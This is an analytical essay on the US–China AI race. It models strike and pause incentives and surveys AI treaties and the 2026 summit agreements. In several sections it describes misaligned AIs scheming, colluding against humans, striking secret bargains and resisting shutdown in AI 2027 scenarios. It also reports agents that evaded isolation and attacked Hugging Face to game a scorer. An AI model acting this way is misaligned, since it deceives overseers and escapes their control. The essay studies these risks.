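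The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a vast secret biological weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did allow inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles within four years. An AI treaty would resemble both in part. Inspectors could count chips much as they counted missiles, but research on algorithms, like research on germs, needs only a small building, so it would be easier to hide.

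Inspections deter the leader from cheating only if getting caught would leave it worse off than keeping the deal. Suppose the leader expects 0.9 from cheating undetected, and that if it is caught, the laggard attacks with the baseline 60% chance of success. The leader then expects 0.66 minus the damage from the war. If it put that damage at 0.3, it would keep to a pause worth 0.5 only if inspectors had at least a 74% chance of catching it in time. The laggard would stay at peace with a lower chance of detection. Even if it is sure the leader will cheat, a 58% chance of catching it brings b down to one third.

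### What openness costs

Openness builds trust but exposes secrets. A stolen algorithm would be of limited use during a pause, but it would shrink the leader's advantage once the pause ended. Inspectors could reduce this risk by checking seals, wiring and power use without reading any code.

Knowing the layout of the data centres makes an attack more likely to succeed. This hardly matters while the pause works, because once b is down to 0.2, even a strike certain to succeed would only break even for the laggard. But if the pause collapsed, b could return to 0.8 while the laggard kept everything its inspectors had learned. If that knowledge raised s from 0.6 to 0.9, the left side of the strike condition would be 0.36 instead of 0.24, so a failed pause could leave the two powers closer to war than if they had never tried one.

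### Promises from a future superpower

The research organisation Forethought points out that a pause is also only a stopgap, because somebody will eventually develop superintelligence. When the pause ends, the laggard again needs a reason to believe the winner will leave it something.

Ukraine's experience shows why a promise alone might not be enough to make a deal hold. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full invasion in 2022. By then Ukraine had no way to punish the broken promise. More encouragingly, the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, so the monopoly was never a decisive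 advantage.

Forethought suggests a kill switch to make promises more credible. American allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which it calls middle powers, would keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking machines in exchange for access to the best AI. If Washington later cut off their access, they could destroy American data centres. The idea came from the AI Futures Project, and a variant puts the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

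A kill switch in Chinese hands would be a form of mutual assured AI malfunction that both sides had agreed to. Suppose it had a 95% chance of working and, because of that agreement, using it would reduce the value of China's outcome by only 0.02, on a scale where the whole future is worth 1. China would then use it unless the American guarantee was worth at least 0.45, nearly as much as the half of the future it expects if nobody wins. The switch would therefore force the leading country to offer fair terms and give it a reason to keep them.

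The leader might even accept the switch. With a guarantee of 0.45, it could expect 0.54, compared with 0.66 minus war damage if it raced and China attacked. It would therefore prefer the switch if it expected war damage of more than 0.12. But a hacker or a false alarm could set the switch off, and a superintelligence might find a way to disable it, leaving China without protection when it needed it.

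### Binding the leader through its own AI

Forethought also proposes that the leader design its superintelligence to refuse to crush other countries. The AI would help the United States grow rich but would never attack the protected countries or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty. The United States would give up an option it may not want anyway, and in return other countries would trade with it, leave its data centres alone and not threaten it with nuclear war.

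Forethought itself raises the objection that a binding guarantee means irrevocably transferring power to AI. If the president could retrain the system, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one, the guarantee would be no more reliable than the president's word. To be bound, the United States would have to be unable to attack even if it passed new laws or sent its army to destroy the AI's data centres. Americans might reasonably think this insane. The permanence that makes the guarantee believable would also make any mistake in the AI's goals permanent, which comes close to the loss of control that a deal is supposed to prevent.

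It would also be very hard to verify. Even inspectors who had watched the whole training run would need to know whether people and other AIs could overpower the system afterwards. Forethought compares this to working out "who would win this civil war". It thinks the realistic path is to hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which humans could no longer take it back. That is easier for Americans to accept, but it gives a rival no clear point at which to feel safe.

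The model doesn't require certainty, however. If China thought a binding AI would preserve its full half of the future, a 35% chance that the binding would last would bring t to 0.175. But the proposal protects a country's sovereignty, not its share of the world economy, and Forethought imagines the United States producing 99% of world output. If Chinese leaders valued independence on those terms at 0.25, they would need to be 70% sure the binding would last to reach the same t. If they valued it at 0.1, even a perfect guarantee would not be enough.

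Forethought warns that middle powers will have less influence the longer they wait, because the United States will be further ahead. China has more to bargain with than they do, including a large nuclear arsenal, but its bargaining power would also shrink as the United States pulled ahead, so it would have to ask for the guarantee before it was sure it needed one.

A pause and a guarantee work better together. A partly effective pause that lowered b only to 0.4 would not prevent an attack by itself, but it would reduce the required guarantee to 0.05, equal to the value of a 20% chance of the poorer independence worth 0.25.

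### The agreements of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The September summit produced the firmest commitments, because both governments published them in nearly the same words. In the Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides would establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

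The White House fact sheet describes the same dialogue and incident channel as the Chinese text, but says "super intelligence" where the Chinese text says "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet doesn't define "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

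Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and AsiaOne quotes him as saying both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders also thought at least "minimum guardrails" would be good but had not discussed what these would be.

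The official Chinese account of Shenzhen, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is much vaguer about AI. It reports Xi's call for safety coordination and human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions or guardrails, and no session of the AI dialogue. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls "strategic stability", but the account doesn't say whether the plan will cover AI.

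| Commitment | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Human involvement in major military action | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Xi calls for human control of AI in general |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in November but undefined, according to Trump | Not mentioned |

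In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new military understanding covers all major military action, but Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it will work.

### How far the agreements move b and t

None of these commitments slows the development of AI, limits chips or lets inspectors into a data centre, so they barely change b. Chinese leaders who put b at 0.8 before the summits would have had no reason to lower it afterwards. Washington even tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

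The incident channel could give only limited help with false alarms. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders raised b from 0.3 to 0.63 when an American company stopped selling access to its best model. Suppose Washington called to say that the company was merely short of chips. A government hiding a takeoff would probably make the same call. If Chinese analysts thought the call was twice as likely when the explanation was true, b would fall only to 0.46, still above the one-third threshold for an attack. To prevent the attack, they would have to think the call was about three and a half times as likely when the explanation was true. Washington could persuade them with evidence, such as by letting Chinese experts see how the company was using its chips, but the September texts don't require it to.

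Human involvement in military decisions makes it less likely that a machine will start or escalate a war by mistake, and the planned memorandum between the armed forces could also help. CBS News reported that analysts valued the September summit mainly because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. But a human can still order a deliberate strike on a data centre, so human involvement has no effect on the strike condition.

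The guarantee, t, has moved even less. The dialogue is supposed to cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, which might one day lead to an offer to share the benefits. So far neither government has promised anything to the loser of the race. A generous estimate of t is 0.01, equivalent to a 2% chance that China would keep its half of the future. The flip point is more than 17 times as high.

This isn't an immediate danger if b is as low as Chinese behaviour suggests. The agreements matter more as a starting point for negotiating a verified pause before a takeoff raises b. The American position makes that difficult. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and many people would see foreign inspectors in American data centres as global governance.

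Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles took six years to negotiate, including a long break, and missiles are easier to count than training runs. If AI treaty talks began in Miami and took as long, they would finish at the end of 2032.

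## Misaligned AI as a third party

A treaty between the United States and China might not bind an AI that one of them had built but couldn't control. An AI with its own goals becomes a third party to the race, and the ending depends partly on those goals.

A misaligned AI can affect the race as a shared hazard, an adviser or a bargainer. As a hazard, it threatens both countries regardless of which one built it, as a virus from one country's laboratory would. As an adviser, it works for one government and misleads it, so that its leaders act on false beliefs about their rival or about the AI itself. As a bargainer, it makes deals with other AIs or foreign governments to secure its own survival or power. One AI can play all three roles at different times.

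### The hazard and the strike condition

A laggard that waits is relying on the leader both to keep its promises and to keep control of its AI. Let m be the chance that a victorious leader loses control, leaving both countries with nothing. The leader's guarantee is then worth only (1 − m)t on average, and the laggard strikes when

b(sv − (1 − m)t) > c.

Suppose the leader has offered a credible guarantee of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.175 needed to prevent an attack, and the other numbers are at baseline. If the leader is certain to keep control, the left side is 0.08, below the cost of 0.1, and the laggard stays at peace. Once m, the chance that the leader loses control, passes one in eight (0.125), the left side exceeds 0.1 and the laggard attacks despite the guarantee.

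Without a guarantee, m makes no difference, because the laggard expects nothing from the leader's victory. The leader can make up for a higher m by offering a larger guarantee. At m = 0.3, a guarantee of 0.25 would keep the peace.

These numbers are based on the assumption that extinction is no worse than defeat. If Chinese leaders instead thought extinction was worse than defeat by as much as defeat is worse than keeping half of the future, they would have another reason to strike, because a strike might prevent extinction. They would then attack once m passed 5%.

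The calculation also assumes that stopping the leader ends the danger. But the laggard might go on to build an AI that was just as likely to escape. A successful strike would then be worth less too, and the condition would become

b(1 − m)(sv − t) > c.

With a guarantee of 0.2, the left side can't rise above 0.08, so the laggard doesn't attack however large m is. Fear of losing control therefore leads to war only if the laggard thinks the leader's AI is the main danger. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. The government gives in to wishful thinking and orders DeepCent to use a quick alignment method, which fails.

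### When both sides would rather pause

The leader also loses everything if its AI escapes, which gives it a reason to stop. In the table, the guarantee stays at 0.2 and a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each side.

| Chance of losing control (m) | Laggard's choice without a pause | Leader's expected share if it races | Does the leader prefer a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Holds back | 0.74 | No |
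| 10% | Holds back | 0.68 | No |
| 20% | Strikes | 0.60 before war damage | If war would cost it more than 0.10 |
| 40% | Strikes | 0.53 before war damage | If war would cost it more than 0.03 |

The laggard prefers a pause in every row because it can expect at most 0.26 without one. Even a leader certain that nobody would attack it would prefer a pause once m passed 37.5%.

Both governments have to see the danger, though. If Washington put m at 5% and Beijing put it at 20%, Washington would see no need to pause and Beijing would attack. The race ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this. Chinese safety researchers have frightened their leader with evidence of misalignment, and he also fears that American AI could bring down his government. He asks for a pause, but Washington, already persuaded that its own AI is probably safe, refuses.

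Expert opinion doesn't settle the value of m. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This isn't an estimate of m, because an AI can seek power without getting it. Two governments could read the same survey and still disagree about whether m is above or below 12.5%.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint AI safety research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail, because it would make the first country to use superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. In the table, research that cut m from 20% to 10% would prevent the attack without either side having to stop.

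### The false peace in the race ending

An adviser can bring on a war by making a strike look cheaper than it is, or prevent one by making it look costlier.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of 2027, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5, and most people with access spend hours a day talking to it. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. China's AI, DeepCent-2, makes the same claim about the United States in Beijing. Each country arms itself and gives its AI more control over its armed forces and factories.

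The AIs benefit from the fear of war but not from war itself, which either might lose to the other. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in its place. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 is also willing to wait, because it cares more about succeeding reliably than quickly.

In 2029 the two AIs propose a treaty under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose supposed goal is for America and China to flourish. Both countries carry out the replacement as promised while international monitors watch. But Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of the two misaligned AIs. The monitors can confirm which AI is running but cannot verify its goals, so the treaty is not a real deal even though both countries fully comply.

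### The bargain in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, only the Chinese AI is misaligned. At a summit in June 2028, some American delegates wear earpieces to get advice from their AI, Safer-4, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to theirs, DeepCent-2. The Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably deceiving its owners. Chinese leaders suspect a trick to get access to the model. They agree to run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. When the Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, the conversation makes no progress.

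The warning is true, but Chinese leaders can learn little from it. The United States would gain if China switched off its best AI, whether or not that AI was loyal, so an American government might issue the same warning either way. This is another case of Fearon's problem of private information, in which the side that knows the truth can't convince the other side of it.

In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and wants resources for its own research. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 would get the rights to most of space and DeepCent-2 would get the rest. DeepCent-2 would also let the Americans replace the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of space. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything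 they want. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup, which the AIs have been planning for years.

The AIs don't trust each other, so they solve the commitment problem by designing Consensus-1 together to enforce the secret terms. Both countries install it on new chips that can run nothing else. Once most chips on both sides run it, a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to win something like a civil war. Forethought's proposal for binding a leader through the leader's own AI works similarly, but in this story the Chinese government doesn't know what it has bound itself to.

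The table, a generalisation from the two endings, shows how the loyalty of each country's AI affects the result when both governments depend on AI advice.

| | Chinese AI is loyal | Chinese AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| American AI is loyal | Governments bargain with honest advice, and the other assumptions decide the ending | China's AI may sell it out, which leads to American dominance |
| American AI is misaligned | America's AI may sell it out, which leads to Chinese dominance | The AIs may arrange a false peace, which leads to loss of control |

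Loyal AI doesn't guarantee a deal. In February 2028, Safer-3, the loyal American AI of the time, gives the president three options: hold back and let China get ahead, race for a crushing advantage, or compromise. It explains that racing could lead to nuclear war and that a compromise would leave more time for caution, but the president chooses to race.

### An AI that looks for allies

In the follow-up to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it seeks computing power and a strong ally. It finds both in China by letting Chinese hackers steal it. DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned and chooses to work with Agent-4. Either would betray the other if it could seize power alone, so they make themselves dependent on each other. The Chinese government, which doesn't know about the alliance, soon freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution. By then the partnership has produced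 a stronger Chinese AI, Deep-2, which remains Agent-4's ally.

Agent-4 then approaches the leaders of several dozen other countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It argues that they needn't trust it completely but should trust Washington even less. Washington responds by offering other governments 15% of America's AI computing power and access to a safer AI, Elara-3, if they allow inspections. It also offers its closest allies votes on some major decisions about AI. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, reject the offer and start using Agent-4.

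This idea predates the story, as Rendall and colleagues quote a 2016 warning by Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence might offer itself to foreign governments, ideally ones with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world. A large lead in the AI race could therefore make other countries more willing to accept a rogue AI's help, because those that expect to lose their independence anyway have less reason to refuse.

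By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and most of that depends on turning people against each other. They also expect Elara-3 to overtake them because the United States has far more computing power. They stir up the tensions that lead to Iran's attack on the data centre and the nuclear threats from Russia and China. Elara-3 advises the White House not to dismiss the threats, because the AIs behind them don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. When Washington holds back, Agent-4 and Deep-2 lose hope of a wider war and offer a settlement.

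Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 and the American side get a quarter each. For the misaligned AIs, a combined three quarters is much better than a 10% chance of getting everything. The American side accepts less than its strength would justify because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. As in the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 enforces both the public treaty and the secret one.

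### Why some misaligned AIs want war

The logic of preventive war applies to AIs as well as to states. In the race ending, Agent-5 grows stronger every month, so it has good reason to keep the peace and wait. In the follow-up, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are about to fall behind, so they have a reason to gamble. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar standoff in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each may want to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

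Exposing a misaligned AI can therefore make the world more dangerous for a while, especially if the AI already has copies or allies abroad. Leaving it running could still be worse, as the race ending shows, so governments have good reason to find misaligned AIs before they gain any allies.

The follow-up ends in peace largely because that version was easier to work out. Its author thought the peace could plausibly have failed, leading to an attempted takeover and a world war. He also tried two endings in which the AIs made no secret bargain for Consensus-1 to enforce, but both ran into problems, so he borrowed the idea of a bargain from *AI 2027*. The two stories are therefore not independent evidence that AIs would make one.

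### What the stories need

These plots work only if AIs have goals that last longer than a single task, AIs built by different countries can coordinate, and governments rely on the AIs' advice.

The treaties also require AIs to solve alignment, which people haven't done, because each AI must trust Consensus-1 to keep to the terms. In the follow-up, the AIs are only fairly certain that they have built the bargain into Consensus-1's goals. If they had been less certain, the weaker ones might have preferred to fight. An AI that could not align its successor would have less reason to create one, which could slow a takeoff.

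### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on coordination comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

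Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them anyway. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

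The agents divided the work among themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the message board passed its work to a successor when its computing budget ran low. The successor handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result, and "recruiters" pressured agents that were low on budget to do the same.

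That is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale without being asked, but weaker evidence that rival countries' AIs could strike a bargain. The agents in the attack all worked for OpenAI, had similar tasks and wanted the same thing, whereas Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have to divide a prize. The agents also got into conflicts over shared work, and during the week under investigation they never found a general way to fool the scorer. They could have passed without one, because they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

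A few agents refused to go along. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to deceive people at Hugging Face. A conspiracy among AIs, like a human one, could fail if even a few members were willing to report it.

### Passing a test and ruling the world

An AI that wants to pass a test is very different from one that wants to rule the world. Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* argues that they were probably seeking high scores, not plotting for the long term. A reader's comment on that essay compares them to drug addicts who steal from their families even though they know they will be caught. Agent-5, by contrast, gives up quick gains for years to make its victory certain.

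The essay still considers score-seeking AI a serious threat and says it can't be trusted with an intelligence explosion. Selfish score-seekers would probably report each other's misconduct for a reward, but they might collude instead if their training had taught them to cooperate. Training AIs to work in teams could therefore also give them the ability to conspire.

A group's project can also outlast its members. The agent that started the message board had a short-term goal, but a successor continued its work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training for success gives AIs goals at several levels, from finishing the current task to gaining abilities that help with every task. An AI with the goal of gaining general abilities would still have that goal after its task was over. This is an argument about how training works, and nobody observed such a goal in the incident.

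*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives Ajeya Cotra's personal view, which the investigators may not all share. She writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden group of AIs running inside an AI company. One reader suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that communication and concealment happened to help.

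The test itself may have provoked the behaviour. Readers discussing the report on the LessWrong forum pointed out that the agents had instructions to hack and that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to hack as intended. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies.

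The investigation couldn't settle the dispute about aims because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Good behaviour doesn't settle it either, because Rendall and colleagues note that leading AIs can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently. Today's behaviour, whether alarming or reassuring, is therefore a poor guide to future aims.

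### Relying on an AI's account

The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the AI reader didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second AI reader thought the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators found no specific evidence that either had intentionally played down the deception.

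Governments would face the same difficulty in a takeoff, with far more to read and less time to read it. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders may rely too heavily on AI's judgement in a crisis, and that apparent success in aligning AI could make them complacent. The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in major military decisions doesn't address this. In the race ending, people still approve the important decisions but almost always do what Agent-5 recommends.

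A government could protect itself by getting advice from AIs that different companies trained in different ways, and by keeping some sources of information that no AI handles. Separately trained AIs might still collude, as they do in the stories, but a plot would need more of them to agree.

If a government gave each of the three requirements (lasting goals, coordination and reliance on advice) a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it held, it would put the chance of all three at 12.5%, which is the flip point for m. But an AI could escape control without making a secret treaty with a rival's AI, so a government that accepted those odds should set m above 12.5%.

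Whether a higher m led to war or a pause would depend on whose AI seemed dangerous. The best-documented incident so far happened at an American company, and Chinese leaders could take it as a reason to fear American AI in particular. If Chinese companies published similar investigations of their own systems, both governments would find it easier to see the danger as shared.

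## What happens when several assumptions change together

The flip points in the strike condition show how far one assumption must change to prevent an attack if the others stay fixed, but the others usually change too. Inspections that calm Chinese fears may also show China which buildings to bomb, and a faster takeoff may affect almost all the assumptions at once.

If the leader's guarantee is worthless (t = 0), the laggard attacks when

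bsv > c.

At baseline the left side is 0.24 and c is 0.1, so the left side has to fall by 58% to prevent an attack. Because b, s and v are multiplied together, several small reductions can have the same effect as one large one.

| What changes | How far each must move |
|---|---|
| One of b, s and v falls | 58% |
| Two of them fall | Just over 35% |
| All three fall | Just over 25% |
| All three fall and c rises by the same percentage | Just over 20% |

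In the third row, b falls to about 0.60, s to 0.45 and v to 0.37. Together, these modest changes could prevent an attack that none of them would prevent alone. If b, s and v were each 10% lower and c 10% higher, the laggard would also hold back for a smaller guarantee, worth 0.09 instead of the usual 0.175.

This arithmetic treats the assumptions as independent, but researchers have studied how they interact by building formal models, writing pairs of stories, running games and sorting possible worlds into a grid.

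### Where racing gives way to pausing

In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, each of two states chooses to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. Pausing means developing AI slowly enough to remove that danger, so a pausing state can still win. The model varies four things:

- the capability gap between the states;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 leaves the loser with nothing;
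- the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe victory;
- uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can.

When the winner takes everything, a cost of 1 means that losing control is worse than defeat by the same amount that victory is better than defeat. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for two evenly matched states.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Cost above which a mutual pause can hold | Cost above which a state pauses whatever its rival does |
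|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Greater uncertainty helps because it makes racing less useful. A state that races against an equal that has paused wins 82% of the time at an uncertainty of 0.1, but only 68% at 0.2. In the last row, two assumptions change together. Either change alone halves the cost at which a mutual pause can hold, and both together cut it by about 85%.

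Between the two thresholds in each row, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on how much the states trust each other.

The effect of the capability gap depends on the harm from losing control. Suppose that harm is set at 2, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1. Evenly matched states can keep a mutual pause. If the leader would win between 58% and 85% of the time when both behave alike, both race. Above 85%, the leader is confident enough to pause even while the laggard races, which is the laggard's only real chance of overtaking. If the harm were 20, both would pause whatever the gap. A study that varied only the gap could therefore find that it decides the outcome or has no effect, depending on the level of harm assumed.

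The paper argues that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, and cites petitions, opinion polls, safety summits and new AI safety institutes. Public concern has clearly grown, but most of the government action the paper cites dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office, and he has dismissed warnings about losing control. In the model, both states also expect the same damage, which may not be true of Washington and Beijing.

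### Why a worse catastrophe may deter nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker result by looking at the last moment of a race. Each side could deploy its AI now, and each expects the other to go ahead if it waits. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of a safe AI, D the damage from a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

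πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and letting the rival go first is worth

−(1 − π)D.

A misaligned AI ruins both countries whoever deploys it, so the damage appears in both expressions and cancels out. Going first is therefore better whenever πV exceeds I.

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being safe, a safe AI is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −200 and deployment itself is worth −5. Deploying then has an expected value of −25 and waiting has one of −80, so the state deploys an AI that it expects to do more harm than good. If a catastrophe were worth −400, the two values would be −105 and −160, and the state would still be 55 better off deploying first. The paper calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

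In an ordinary nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −80, so if the other numbers stay the same, the state doesn't attack.

A government that trusts its own AI more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AI has only a 50% chance of being safe, waiting is worth −100 and the gain from going first rises from 55 to 75. If the damage from a catastrophe rises to 400, the gain rises to 95. In this case a worse catastrophe makes racing more attractive, so the government most afraid of misaligned AI may hurry the most.

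Sharing the benefits of a safe AI would weaken this motive. In the first example, the loser would need to receive about 46% of them before going first stopped being worthwhile. The paper also suggests making whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the damage. That might restrain a company, but it's hard to see which court could make a superpower pay.

### Why the models disagree

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is closer to the moratorium paper. In this RAND model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and exactly one gets AGI. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downside of hurrying, both tend to accelerate. If the downside is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

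*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, gives the United States and China more ways to hurt each other. In its simplest game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others.

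A worse catastrophe encourages restraint in three of these models but not in the fourth. The results differ because the models differ in how much danger a state can remove by holding back.

Take the earlier numbers, in which a state gains 55 by going first and the expected damage from a catastrophe is 80. Let f be the fraction of that damage that the state's own restraint would prevent. It holds back if

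80f > 55,

which means that f must exceed 69%. If a catastrophe cost twice as much, f would have to exceed only 34%. But if f is zero, no catastrophe is bad enough to matter.

The suicide-region paper sets f, the share of the catastrophe risk that a state removes by pausing, at zero, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway. In the nuclear comparison, f is 100%. In the moratorium paper, f depends on whether the rival has paused. When two equal states race, the chance of a catastrophe is 15%. If one state pauses alone, the chance falls only to about 12%, so f is 18%. If the other state then pauses too, the chance falls from 12% to zero, so f is 100%. This is why a mutual pause can hold when the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1.6, while a state won't pause alone until the harm reaches 8.9.

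Timing explains much of the remaining difference. The suicide-region paper notes that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in its own model the rival is already accelerating. Both could accurately describe the same race at different times. In late 2026 neither government is about to deploy superintelligence, so each can still influence what the other does, and fear of losing control can still lead to a deal. Once each side expects the other to deploy within weeks, that fear may no longer lead to one. Inspections would help by assuring each government that its rival had paused as well.

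How a model can end also depends on what its states can do. If they can only race or pause, they can't go to war, however hostile they are. Root's states can sabotage and strike, so the absence of war from the other models isn't evidence that war is unlikely.

### Two stories and five changes

The AI Futures Project made two main changes in its follow-up to *AI 2027*: American companies compete more closely, and Agent-4 resists shutdown. Separating the effects of these changes takes four stories, one with neither change, one with only closer competition, one with only the resistance to shutdown, and one with both. The project's stories cover only the first and last of these cases.

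| | Agent-4 accepts shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant American company | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Missing |
| Three close American rivals | Missing | The follow-up |

Counting the three smaller changes, to alignment, the government's competence and AI's persuasiveness, a full comparison would take 32 stories.

One of the smaller changes, easier alignment, may matter most. The follow-up ends in peace partly because Elara-3, the American AI, is aligned, tells the White House about the secret offer and advises restraint. The author says he had Elaris succeed in aligning it partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. If alignment were as hard as they think, all three AIs in the final negotiation might have been misaligned, leaving people with no honest representative. Humans would then probably have lost control, even with the same three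 companies and the same escape.

The effect of competition also depends on how much effort companies put into safety at the start of the story. Close rivals would be expected to put less into safety, but the OpenBrain of *AI 2027* already devotes only 3% of its computing power to alignment. The author gives this effect little weight because there is little left to cut. In his story, competition mostly helps, because companies sell powerful AI earlier, the public sees the harm it can do, and one of several AIs turns out well. If OpenBrain had been devoting 30% to alignment, the same competition might have made the world more dangerous.

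The two endings of *AI 2027* make a cleaner comparison because they share a history up to the committee's vote. But the slowdown ending also depends on the researchers aligning the next systems. If they had failed, the vote to slow down might only have postponed the catastrophe.

Even if only one assumption changes between two scenarios, they might end differently by chance. Kokotajlo thought that the follow-up could also have ended in a world war or an outright American victory, so one set of assumptions may allow three endings. Someone would have to run each version many times to tell whether the changed assumption affected the outcome.

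### Forty-three games

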